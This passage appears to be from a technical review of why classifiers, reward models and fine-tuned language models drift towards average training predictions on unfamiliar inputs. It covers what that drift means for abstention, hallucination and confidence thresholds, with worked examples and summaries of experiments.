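Most tests of language models use the grading in the first row, which gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Their preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives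 3, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses. Partial credit for "I don't know" can replace the penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, the threshold is also 75%.

Chow's rule requires the probability of each class given the picture. A fully reverted agent in effect uses the class frequencies from training. These are the correct probabilities if the picture contains no usable information and the unfamiliar pictures have the same mix of classes as the training data. If 90% of the blurred pictures show automobiles, as in training, answering "automobile" earns 0.5 on average, and abstaining would be too cautious. If only half of them do, the same answer earns −1.5 on average (own arithmetic). Covariate shift allows such a change in the mix of classes.

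### Partial reversion

An agent can become cautious well before its predictions reach the average. Take the original task with ten equal classes and a picture of an automobile. If the picture is clear, the model predicts +1 for "automobile". Suppose that blur mixes this prediction with the constant −3.5, which gets a share $s$:

$$(1-s)\cdot 1 + s\cdot(-3.5) = 1 - 4.5\,s$$

The prediction for abstaining stays at 0, because the familiar value and the constant are both 0. The predictions for the other nine classes stay at −3.5 or below. The agent therefore switches to abstaining when $1 - 4.5s$ reaches 0, at $s = 1/4.5$, or about 22% (own arithmetic).

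| Share of the constant | Prediction for "automobile" | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.00 | answers |
| 10% | +0.55 | answers |
| 20% | +0.10 | answers |
| 30% | −0.35 | abstains |
| 100% | −3.50 | abstains |

The agent switches to the cautious action early because the penalty is large. A predicted reward of 0 corresponds to an 80% chance of being right, and full reversion to the average prediction would lower that chance from 100% to 10%. With a penalty of 1, the agent would switch when the prediction had drifted 56% of the way to the average, and with a penalty of 9, 11% of the way. The agent switches after less drift if the picture was already doubtful. For example, if the model would have predicted +0.5 without the blur, a drift of 12.5% is enough.

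How far the prediction falls beyond the threshold makes no difference to the choice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about Chow's rule: with a threshold of 80%, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. This is encouraging, because measured reversion is often incomplete. The average confidence of 72% that Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifiers had on photographs of scenes is already below the threshold for a penalty of 4, although it is above the threshold for a penalty of 1. (An average doesn't tell how many individual scenes were above 80%, and these were ordinary classifiers, not reward models.)

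Partial reversion to the average prediction can be safer than full reversion. For example, an agent could be trained on the earlier dataset with 90% automobiles, with the other nine classes sharing the remaining 10% equally, and then shown an increasingly blurred cat. As the blur increases, the predicted reward for answering "cat" falls from +1 towards −3.94, while the predicted reward for "automobile" rises from −4 towards +0.5. The agent answers "cat" until the constant average makes up 20% of its prediction, then abstains, and answers "automobile" from 89% onwards (own arithmetic). A test with only moderately blurred cats would therefore suggest that the agent is cautious, even though it answers "automobile" when the cats are blurred enough.

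These figures assume that all the predictions drift at the same rate, which real networks need not do.

### Rewards recorded only for chosen actions

So far the training data have included the reward of every action on every picture, but records of past behaviour include only the reward of the action taken. If a deployed system answered "automobile", its log contains the reward for that answer but not the reward that "truck" or abstaining would have received. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) calls this bandit feedback and describes learning from it as fundamentally different from learning from correct labels.

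Kang and colleagues write the constant for their reward model in a form that covers both kinds of data. For action $a$, it is

$$\frac{\sum_i r_i\,\mathbb{1}[a_i = a]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]}$$

where $a_i$ is the action in record $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if that action was $a$ and 0 otherwise. The average therefore covers only the occasions on which somebody or something chose $a$. It comes to −3.5 for each class if the choices were random, because a random answer is right one time in ten. A competent system does not choose at random.

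Suppose the log comes from a policy that was right in 95% of its answers, whichever class it named. Of 1,000 records with the answer "automobile", 950 have a reward of +1 and 50 have a reward of −4, so the average is (950 − 200)/1,000 = +0.75. The same holds for the other nine classes, while abstaining still averages 0. A reward model that reverts to these averages predicts a higher reward for every class than for abstaining, so an agent that follows it no longer abstains (own arithmetic). Partial reversion doesn't bring abstaining back, because any mixture of +1 and +0.75 is above 0.

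The averages turn negative only if the logged policy was right less than 80% of the time, the abstention threshold. He and colleagues show that a policy that answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold will be right at least that often among its answers, provided it knows its true chances. So the more sensibly the old system chose when to answer, the less caution a new agent gets from reverting to the average of the old system's log. Deliberately including random answers in the log would help by lowering the averages. If more than about 18% of the logged answers were random guesses, the class averages would fall below 0 (own arithmetic).

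If the old policy never abstained, the formula for abstaining becomes 0/0. The squared-error loss then doesn't constrain the output for abstaining, so its value depends on the starting weights and on what the shared layers learned from other actions. Engineers who know that abstaining earns 0 can avoid this problem by fixing the output at 0.

With logged data, an action can also be unfamiliar even when the picture is familiar. The log pairs a clear picture of a cat with the answer "automobile" only if the old policy made that mistake. If the old policy never did and the model falls back on +0.75 for that answer, it overestimates the reward by 4.75.

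Methods that skip the reward model and fit a policy directly to the log can fail in a related way. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) discusses an earlier example in which every logged reward is positive, so flexible policies overfit by making the logged actions more probable, whether or not those actions were good. Adding 5 to every reward in the CIFAR-10 task would make all of them positive, but it would not change the choices of an agent that compares predicted rewards, because every average would rise by 5, including the one for abstaining.

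### A classifier with no label for abstaining

Cross-entropy training leads to a different fallback. Kang and colleagues compare their reward model with a standard classifier that predicts the probability that each action is the best one. The best action on every training picture is to name the correct class, so "abstain" never appears as a label.

Gradient descent changes the classifier's raw score for action $a$, on a picture with label $y$, in proportion to

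$$\mathbb{1}[a = y] - P(a)$$

The first term is always 0 for abstaining, so every training step lowers its score. The optimal constant solution gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% and abstaining 0%. On an unfamiliar picture, a classifier that has fully reverted to this solution rates all ten classes about equally, and small leftover differences determine which one it picks. If the unfamiliar pictures are spread evenly over the classes, these guesses earn −3.5 on average.

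Adding "abstain" as a label for some training pictures would change the fallback, but the change would not depend on the penalty for errors. If a share $u$ of the pictures had that label and the ten classes split the rest equally, abstaining would become the most probable action once $u$ exceeded 1/11, or about 9% (own arithmetic). The threshold is the same for a penalty of 4 or 400, because the penalty does not appear in the cross-entropy loss.

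A simpler solution is to keep the classifier and change the decision rule. The agent can put each class probability into the formula $p_k(1+c) - c$ and abstain if every result is negative. If ten classes each have a probability of 10%, each result is −3.5, as in the reward model. The reward model learns the penalty $c$ from the training rewards, whereas here an engineer has to specify it but can change it later without retraining.

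### Indifference in preference-trained reward models

The CIFAR-10 agent is cautious because it has numerical rewards and a separate output for each action, which lets each action have its own average. A typical preference-trained reward model has neither. It gives each answer to a question a single score, and only the differences between scores matter, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

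*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the scores approach the true rewards, but only up to an additive constant. More data do not determine that constant, so a negative score does not mean that an answer is bad or that saying nothing would be better.

If such a model ignores its inputs, it gives every answer, including "I don't know", the same score and predicts a preference of 50% for every pair. The optimal constant solution therefore favors neither guessing nor abstaining, whereas the CIFAR-10 model's −3.5 favors abstaining.

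Numerical rewards alone would not solve this. A squared-error model that received the picture and the action as input but ignored both would predict the average reward for every action, including abstaining. With equally many records of all eleven actions, that average would be (10 × −3.5 + 0)/11, or about −3.2 (own arithmetic). The agent would again have no reason to prefer one action to another.

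Complete indifference is an extreme case. A reward model that can no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones may still distinguish "I don't know" from a substantive answer. Its optimal scoring then gives all substantive answers one score and "I don't know" another. The score for "I don't know" minus the score for a substantive answer is optimally $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$, where $w$ is the share of training pairs comparing the two in which people preferred "I don't know". If they preferred it in 30% of pairs, "I don't know" scores 0.85 lower than a guess. If they preferred it in 70%, it scores 0.85 higher (own arithmetic).

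Suppose people always prefer a right answer to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. The fallback of a reward model trained on these comparisons favours answering if more than 50% of the substantive answers in the training pairs are right. The penalty for an error doesn't change this threshold, because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. If 60% of the answers are right, the fallback therefore favours answering. But if a right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer lost 4, answers of that quality would earn −1 on average, and the numerical reward model would favour abstaining.

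The best-fitting scores generally depend on the policy that supplied the training answers, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proved and Ackermann and colleagues later showed. For example, if a stronger language model wrote the answers and 95% of them were right, "I don't know" would win only 5% of its comparisons and score 2.9 points lower than those answers (own arithmetic).

### Constant reward and the reference policy

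An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action has no basis for choosing when all the scores are equal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the penalty for leaving the reference policy settles the matter. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the predicted reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities are from those of the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it is 0 only when the two are identical. The optimum has a known form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) takes as its starting point:

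$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that no other policy achieves as high an objective as $\pi^*$. The objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, so it is highest when the two are equal.

If the reward model gives every answer to a prompt the same score $k$, the factor $e^{k/\beta}$ comes out of the sum. The reference probabilities add up to 1, so $Z(x) = e^{k/\beta}$. The factor then cancels, which leaves $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ (own derivation). The value of $k$ doesn't matter because every policy earns the same reward and only the penalty differs between them. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the reference policy as a prior belief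 and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence that updates it. A constant reward provides no evidence for one answer over another, so it leaves the prior unchanged.

The trained policy is then exactly as cautious as the reference policy. Suppose that on an obscure question the reference policy makes a confident guess 70% of the time, gives a hedged answer 20% and admits ignorance 10%. The table shows the optimal policy for $\beta = 0.5$ (own arithmetic).

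| Reward model's scores | Guess | Hedged answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Guess 1 point lower | 24% | 51% | 25% |
| Guess 1 point higher | 95% | 4% | 2% |

Kalai and colleagues give some reason to expect a reference policy to guess. They derive a lower bound on errors after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The reference policy has usually been trained further on example answers, and it can be more cautious if those examples include admissions of ignorance. Even a cautious reference policy gives limited protection when an agent acts over many steps.

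The derivation describes the optimum for each prompt separately, but one network answers all prompts, so what it learns on familiar prompts can change its behaviour on an unfamiliar one, even where the reward is constant. Nearly constant scores can also have a large effect. A common training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. He and colleagues show that when a group contains only two different reward values, the result depends on how many answers received each value, not on the gap between the values. They worry that the size of the penalty then has no effect on a model that is learning to abstain. For the same reason, scores of 0.501 and 0.499, split evenly over the group, change the policy as much as rewards of +1 and −4 would (own arithmetic). Random differences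 of that size should largely cancel out over many prompts, but a slight, consistent bias towards longer answers, for example, would not.

For a reward model to discourage guessing on unfamiliar questions, it has to score guesses lower because they are uncertain. A single score contains no information about uncertainty, so developers have to obtain it separately, for example from the disagreement between several reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives what to do with it. If the uncertainty about a reward follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a pessimistic design replaces the score with

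$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ for the guess, no uncertainty about the other two answers and $\beta = 0.5$, the deduction is 1 point, which gives the second row of the table. The same paper shows that averaging over the uncertainty under the Bayesian reading adds $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ instead. In the resulting third row, the policy guesses 95% of the time because the quality of the guess is uncertain.

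## Controlled experiments on image and text classifiers

An agent becomes cautious by default only if its reward model's predictions drift far enough towards the training averages to change its choice. Kang and colleagues tested for this drift on eight datasets, using ordinary classifiers, reward models and networks that predict a quantity such as a person's age. The predictions usually moved towards the optimal constant solution as the inputs became less familiar. They moved away from it on adversarial images and under one kind of image noise, and these exceptions help explain when to expect the drift.

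### Eight datasets and three losses

In each experiment, the researchers trained a network on one dataset and tested it on another with the same kind of labels but a different style, quality or origin.

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Artificially corrupted pictures | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Sketches, and renditions in other styles | ResNet50 |
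| OfficeHome, product images | Photos, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
| BREEDS living-17 | Same classes, different subclasses | ResNet18 |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | Same classes, different subclasses | ResNet18 |
| SkinLesionPixels | Skin images from patients in other countries | ResNet34 |
| UTKFace, faces | Blurred faces | VGG-style |
| Amazon reviews | Misclassified reviews by other users | DistilBERT |

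ResNet and VGG are families of convolutional networks, which pass small filters over a picture to detect local patterns. DistilBERT is a compact transformer for text. Kang and colleagues trained each model five times to see how much the results varied between runs.

On the six datasets with class labels, they trained classifiers with cross-entropy and reward models with squared error, using the same rewards as in the CIFAR-10 abstention task. UTKFace and SkinLesionPixels have numerical labels, so they trained those networks with a Gaussian likelihood.

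### Measuring unfamiliarity and distance

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a second, deliberately simple model to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. For images, an existing ResNet18 extracted features from each image, and a linear classifier trained on equal shares of both sets used them to estimate the probability that the image came from the test set. For text, they used a DistilBERT classifier. The out-of-distribution score is the average estimated probability over the test set. A score of 0.5 means the second model cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

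The score measures how recognisable a test set is, which is not quite the same as how hard it is. If someone picked all the red cars out of the training photographs and used them as a test set, the second model would spot them easily and the score would be high, but the original network would have no trouble with them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think the score tracks difficulty on their own datasets. The score also reaches its maximum once the second model separates two collections perfectly, so a more extreme shift can't raise it any further.

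For classifiers and Gaussian networks, the distance to the optimal constant solution is the average KL divergence between the network's predicted distribution and the constant one:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(y \mid x_i)\,\|\,P_{f^*_{\text{constant}}}(y)\big)$$

With ten equally common classes, this is 0 when the network gives every class 10% and $\log 10$, or about 2.30, when it is certain of one class. A top probability of 72%, with the rest spread evenly, gives 1.09.

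For reward models, the distance is the squared difference between the predicted rewards and the constant, summed over all eleven outputs. On a clear CIFAR-10 picture, a perfect reward model predicts +1 for the right class and −4 for the other nine, and the constant is −3.5 for every class, so the distance is $4.5^2 + 9 \times 0.5^2 = 22.5$. If all the predictions drift at the same rate, the agent switches to abstaining 22% of the way to the constant, when the distance has fallen to 13.6. The agent's behaviour can therefore change completely after only a modest fall in the distance.

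Averaging over a test set hides differences between pictures. If a classifier is certain about half of the pictures and has fully reverted on the other half, the average distance is 1.15. The average is almost the same if the classifier gives its top class 72% on every picture. An agent that answers only when the top class gets more than 80% would abstain on half of the pictures in the first case and on all of them in the second.

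Kang and colleagues add that the distances are comparable only between datasets with roughly the same mix of labels. With the training set of 90% automobiles, a classifier that recognises every picture with certainty has a distance of 0.11 on a test set of automobiles and 4.50 on a test set of cats. The small distance on automobiles would look like strong reversion, although the classifier has not reverted at all.

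### The drift and a simpler explanation

For all three losses, predictions were closer to the optimal constant solution on test sets with higher out-of-distribution scores. The trend held fairly consistently across images and text, types of network and types of shift. It describes averages over whole test sets, so any particular unfamiliar input may not produce a near-average prediction.

Unfamiliar inputs might instead make all of a network's outputs smaller, which would explain the classifiers' behavior just as well. The ten class scores would then approach 0, and softmax turns ten equal scores into probabilities of 10% each. On a balanced dataset, the optimal constant solution gives the same probabilities.

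To distinguish between the two explanations, Kang and colleagues trained Gaussian networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, treating the labels as continuous values. They tested these networks on images of automobiles with increasing noise and on the digit 6 rotated by increasing angles. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so more rotation doesn't always make the image less familiar. The predicted variance rose towards that of the constant solution, whereas it should have fallen if the outputs were merely shrinking. For ten equally common digits, with the digit itself as the label, the constant solution is a bell curve with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.9.

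This argument depends somewhat on how a network represents its uncertainty. If the network outputs the logarithm of the standard deviation, shrinking a negative output towards 0 raises the standard deviation, but only up to 1.

When Kang and colleagues added noise to pictures of automobiles, the reward model's average predictions approached the constant solution, which is −3.5 for each class. This is further evidence that the outputs do not merely shrink, because shrinking would bring the predicted reward of every action to 0.

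The evidence from text is much weaker than the evidence from images. It comes from a single dataset, and to amplify the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the new users' reviews that the model misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could bring the average prediction closer to the constant even if the users had not changed. The misclassified reviews may also have a different mix of labels from the training data.

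### Weak signals and leftover biases

Kang and colleagues theorize that unfamiliar inputs produce a weak signal in a network's later layers, and that the network's constants then determine the output. They checked each step of this theory in a four-layer MNIST network and a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10.

The first measurement compares the strength of the signal after a layer has multiplied its incoming features $\phi(x)$ by its weight matrix $W$:

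$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\,\|W\phi(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\,\|W\phi(x)\|^2}$$

In the later layers, this ratio fell consistently as the digits turned further or the noise increased. The loss of signal also grew from one layer to the next.

The second measurement concerns the cause. Let the columns of $V$ be the directions in which the weight matrix responds most strongly. The share of a feature vector that lies in those directions is

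$$\frac{\|V V^\top \phi(x)\|^2}{\|\phi(x)\|^2}$$

In the trained networks, this share also fell as the inputs shifted further from the training data. Unfamiliar inputs therefore lost signal at least partly because their features pointed in directions that the weights respond to weakly.

For the third measurement, Kang and colleagues calculated what a network would output if the signal entering one of its last layers were exactly zero, so that only the biases and the remaining layers determined the result. In both the cross-entropy and the squared-error models, this output was close to the optimal constant solution. A reward model that loses its signal therefore predicts roughly the average training reward for each action.

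They repeated the analysis with a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and renditions, and found the same trends. They also compared otherwise identical networks with no normalisation, with layer normalisation and with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its average and spread over a batch of inputs. The trends were similar in all three versions, both for small networks on rotated digits and for AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures.

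Layer normalisation largely resets the length of a layer's features, so an early loss of length can't simply carry through to the output. Given the result for layer normalisation, the direction of the features probably matters too.

These measurements show the proposed steps occurring together, which is good evidence but not proof that each step causes the next. A stricter test would change a trained network's biases and check whether its predictions on unfamiliar inputs change accordingly.

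### Agents that could abstain

Kang and colleagues then tested whether the drift makes agents cautious in practice, on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets. They kept the rewards of +1, −4 and 0 and compared three agents:

- **Reward prediction:** The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward.
- **Standard classification:** The agent takes the action that its classifier rates as most likely to be the best one. Abstaining is never the best action in the training data.
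- **Oracle:** The agent uses a classifier whose confidence the researchers corrected on the unfamiliar test set itself. It answers only if its top probability exceeds the best threshold for these rewards, which is 80%.

The oracle needs labelled examples of the unfamiliar data, which no real agent would have. Kang and colleagues use it as an upper bound on the achievable reward. However, it is the best threshold rule only if the corrected probabilities are accurate for individual pictures, and dividing all class scores by a single constant, as the correction does, does not guarantee this.

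On familiar data, the three agents earned similar rewards. As the shift increased, the reward-prediction agent and the oracle abstained more often, while the standard classifier almost never did. The reward-prediction agent's advantage in reward over the standard classifier also grew. Kang and colleagues report the rates and rewards only in graphs, but they describe this advantage as substantial compared with how far the agent still fell short of the oracle.

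The standard classifier is easy to beat under these rewards, since even an agent that abstained on every picture would outscore it wherever the classifier's accuracy fell below 80%. On familiar data, the reward-prediction agent did better than always abstaining and performed about as well as the other two.

The comparison with a classifier that cannot use the penalty shows that the fallback matters, but not that predicting rewards is the best way to make an agent cautious. A classifier with the same 80% threshold but no correction on unfamiliar data would have been a stronger baseline. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not better than the best existing ones, and that they wanted to show how the optimal constant solution influences decisions on unfamiliar inputs.

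Engineers can also train a network to abstain on purpose. Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for regression problems*, do this for climate predictions. Their network predicts a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and its loss on an example is

$$-q\log p - \alpha\log q, \qquad q = \min\!\big(1,\,(\kappa/\sigma)^2\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability density that the network gives to the true value, $\kappa$ is a reference level for the uncertainty and $\alpha$ sets the price of being unsure. If $\sigma$ is twice $\kappa$, the example counts only a quarter as much in the first term, but the network pays an extra $\alpha \log 4$. After training, it abstains whenever $\sigma$ exceeds a threshold.

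In one demonstration, 30% of the training points lay close to a line and 70% formed a shapeless cloud. The network was meant to predict the points near the line and abstain on the cloud, and its abstention rate settled almost as soon as the new loss took effect. But the network could learn where its predictions were poor because the cloud was part of its training data, whereas reversion concerns inputs for which there were no such examples.

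### Adversarial digits and artificial wrinkles

Kang and colleagues describe two cases in which predictions moved away from the optimal constant solution. One of two workshop versions of their work was titled *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*, which allows for such cases.

The first case is an MNIST classifier tested on adversarial digits, which the researchers made with the fast gradient sign method. This method changes each pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss. These digits had a higher out-of-distribution score than ordinary ones, but the classifier's predictions for them were further from the constant. The adversarial digits also had larger features in every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack finds inputs whose features align unusually well with the weights, which is the reverse of what happened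 to rotated digits.

The second case, which involves no attacker, concerns the networks that predict a person's age from a UTKFace photograph. Blurring the faces moved the predictions towards the constant and tended to shrink the features in an internal layer. When the pictures were instead corrupted with impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark specks over them, the features grew, the predicted ages rose, and the predictions moved further from the constant as the noise increased.

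Kang and colleagues are not sure why blur and noise have opposite effects. They guess that the networks use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blur removes texture and noise adds it, so a noisy photograph of a young face may contain much of the texture that the networks associate with age.

If this is right, whether predictions revert to the average depends on which features a change adds or removes, not just on how strange the picture looks. A reward model could fail in the same way. If a strange input contained a feature associated with high rewards in training, the predicted reward could rise and the agent would act confidently.

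### The familiarity hypothesis

The age example fits the familiarity hypothesis, an earlier idea about why classifiers react to new objects. Under this hypothesis, class scores fall mainly because familiar features are missing, not because the network detects anything new.

The hypothesis comes from research on open-set recognition, in which some test pictures belong to categories absent from training. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes the usual test. A network trained only on the familiar categories receives equal numbers of familiar and novel pictures, which are then ranked by a familiarity score, such as the highest class probability. This differs from covariate shift in the strict sense because none of the available classes is correct for a novel picture.

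Measurements of feature activity support the hypothesis. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, on average, pictures of those classes activate about ten features above a fixed level, while pictures of the other four classes activate about six. In another network, the loss of features that normally raise a class score explains almost all the variation in how far scores fall on new objects.

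Hiding familiar features should then make a familiar object seem new. Blurring the familiar objects in a set of photographs did lower the AUROC for telling them from new objects, from 67% to 54%, close to chance.

The familiarity hypothesis largely matches the first half of the explanation by Kang and colleagues, since both say that unfamiliar pictures produce a weaker signal. It doesn't predict what the network outputs once the signal is gone, whereas Kang and colleagues trace that output to the network's biases and compare it with the optimal constant solution.

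A single measure of strangeness would miss some failures. If a photograph shows a dog next to a machine that the network has never seen, the dog's familiar features keep the highest class score high. An agent that relies on reversion towards average predictions to detect the machine would probably not abstain. The agent might abstain if a bush hides most of the dog, even though the dog is ordinary.

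More varied training helps to some extent. When a CIFAR-100 network was trained on 90 classes instead of 10, the AUROC for separating the original ten classes from new ones rose from 76% to 89%, but new objects still activated fewer features than familiar ones.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied 44 more recent ImageNet models with many architectures and training methods. They write that unfamiliar inputs do not generally have smaller features, and that earlier reports of smaller features came mostly from simple networks with very long training.

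Müller and Hein's main example is SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The length of its features just before the last layer varies a great deal among familiar pictures, both between classes and within a class. This variation makes a common detector of unfamiliar inputs less reliable. The detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average while allowing for how features normally vary. When set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the detector also accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar pictures in NINCO. With a similar model whose feature lengths varied less, it accepted 31.3%.

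Rescaling every feature vector to the same length consistently improved the detector across the 44 models, so the direction of the vectors must carry much of the information about how familiar an input is.

That is compatible with the results of Kang and colleagues, who measured the signal after multiplication by the weights, because long features can still produce a weak signal if they align poorly with the weights. Müller and Hein also observe that black or single-colour images often do produce small features, because such images contain little variation to activate the network. This makes them good candidates for reversion. But these results concern features and detectors, so they don't establish how close the models' predictions come to the optimal constant solution.

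*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives another account, which treats a network's prediction as the sum of the corrections it receives during training. The correction that a training example contributes to the prediction for a new input depends on how similarly the network's outputs for the two inputs respond to changes in the weights. Unfamiliar inputs should therefore receive only weak or ambiguous corrections.

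The paper illustrates this with a network trained on the digits 0 to 4. The researchers map how changes in the weights affect the network's response to each picture. After 200 passes through the training data, the digits 0 to 4 form separate clusters on this map, while the digits 5 to 9 remain mixed together.

Reversion is still possible under this view, because changing the last bias shifts the output equally for every input. An unfamiliar digit would then receive the full correction from that bias, even if it received little from the rest of the network. Whether the result is the optimal constant solution depends on the value the bias has after training, which clusters on a map can't show.

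*Exactness at Inference* (September 2026) argues that predictions diverge outside the training range, but accepts the finding by Kang and colleagues as a counterexample. It treats reversion and divergence as two forms of the same failure, because the network has not computed the true function in either case.

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated Kang and colleagues' classifier experiments. No one seems to have published a measurement of the distance to the optimal constant solution in much larger image models either. The evidence for reversion in classifiers therefore still comes mainly from one research group and from networks that are small by current standards.

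## Controlled experiments on fine-tuned language models

The classifiers and reward models in the previous section reverted to a constant that depends on their whole training set. Developers first pretrain language models, then fine-tune them by training them further on a smaller set of examples of a particular task. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* argues that when a question is beyond a fine-tuned model's knowledge, the model's output instead drifts towards whatever would have worked best on the fine-tuning examples that were also beyond its knowledge.

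### The best blind guess

Suppose one fine-tuning example asks for the capital of France and another for the birthplace of an obscure engraver. The pretrained model already links the first question to its answer, so fine-tuning only has to strengthen the link. For the engraver there is no link to strengthen. Training can still lower the loss on such examples by teaching the model what sort of answer they usually have. The best it can do without using the question is

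$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(g, s_i)$$

Here $g$ is a single distribution over responses, $U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, and $s_i$ is the supervision for example $i$, which is a target answer in supervised training or a reward function in reinforcement learning. The formula is the same as for the optimal constant solution, but with the familiar examples left out. The researchers call this distribution an intelligent "blind guess". They hypothesise that a model learns it during fine-tuning and defaults to it when a new question is unfamiliar.

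For open questions, the guess must depend at least partly on the question. A model that ignored the question "Who painted this?" would give a random answer from its training set, perhaps the name of a river, whereas real models name a plausible painter. The formula is therefore best read as a claim about the type of response, such as a specific answer or "I don't know". It can be tested literally only on multiple-choice questions.

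The researchers measured how unfamiliar a question was by giving the pretrained model a few solved examples followed by the question, and recording how badly it did. On MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, the unfamiliarity score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct letter. In supervised training, questions counted as unfamiliar if they scored above 0.36, a probability below about 70%. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, the score is the number of wrong answers in 12 attempts, and questions with more than six wrong answers counted as unfamiliar.

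The test questions came from the same collections as the fine-tuning questions and looked just like them. Only the model's knowledge of the answers varied, so this unfamiliarity differs from that of a blurred photograph. The score also combines ignorance with error. A model with no information about the answer gives each letter 25% and scores 1.39, so any higher score means it favoured a wrong answer.

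### Supervised training

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, by training a few added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. For MMLU, they made half of the fine-tuning examples familiar and half unfamiliar. In one version, the target answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the familiar examples kept this even spread, but the targets for the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C.

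The second version distinguishes between the two candidate defaults. B and C each made up 37.5% of the targets in the full fine-tuning data, and A and D each made up 12.5%. Among the unfamiliar examples alone, B and C each made up 50%. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached the 50/50 split, even when the correct answer was A or D. The predictions of the model from the first version approached 25% for each letter.

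On TriviaQA, the researchers trained three models on the same questions with different labels. The first model trained on the correct answer to every question. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". For the third, they used the same number of "I don't know" labels but assigned them to randomly chosen questions.

The first model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar, which is expected because the familiarity score itself counts wrong answers. The second increasingly replied "I don't know". The third, the control, also said "I don't know", but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. This shows that admissions of ignorance make a model sensibly cautious only if they are attached to the questions it can't answer, however many it sees.

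The published version of the paper repeats the TriviaQA experiments with Mistral 7B, another small open model, and finds the same behaviour.

The second model learned to abstain because its training data included unfamiliar questions paired with the desired reply. In this respect it resembles the climate network of Barnes and Barnes more than the CIFAR-10 reward model.

The hypothesis also assumes that the model never properly learns the unfamiliar answers, but with enough training it can. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that the model's tendency to make things up rises linearly with the number of new facts it learns. Relabelling unfamiliar examples would also avoid this, because the model would have no new facts to memorise.

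### Two rewards for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is the action with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar examples. The researchers gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and trained one model with a reward of −3 for abstaining and another with a reward of 0. On MMLU, abstaining meant choosing a fifth option, E. A random guess among the four real options earns

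$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot(-3) = -1.75$$

| Reward for abstaining | Random guess | Abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.75 | −3 | guess |
| 0 | −1.75 | 0 | abstain |

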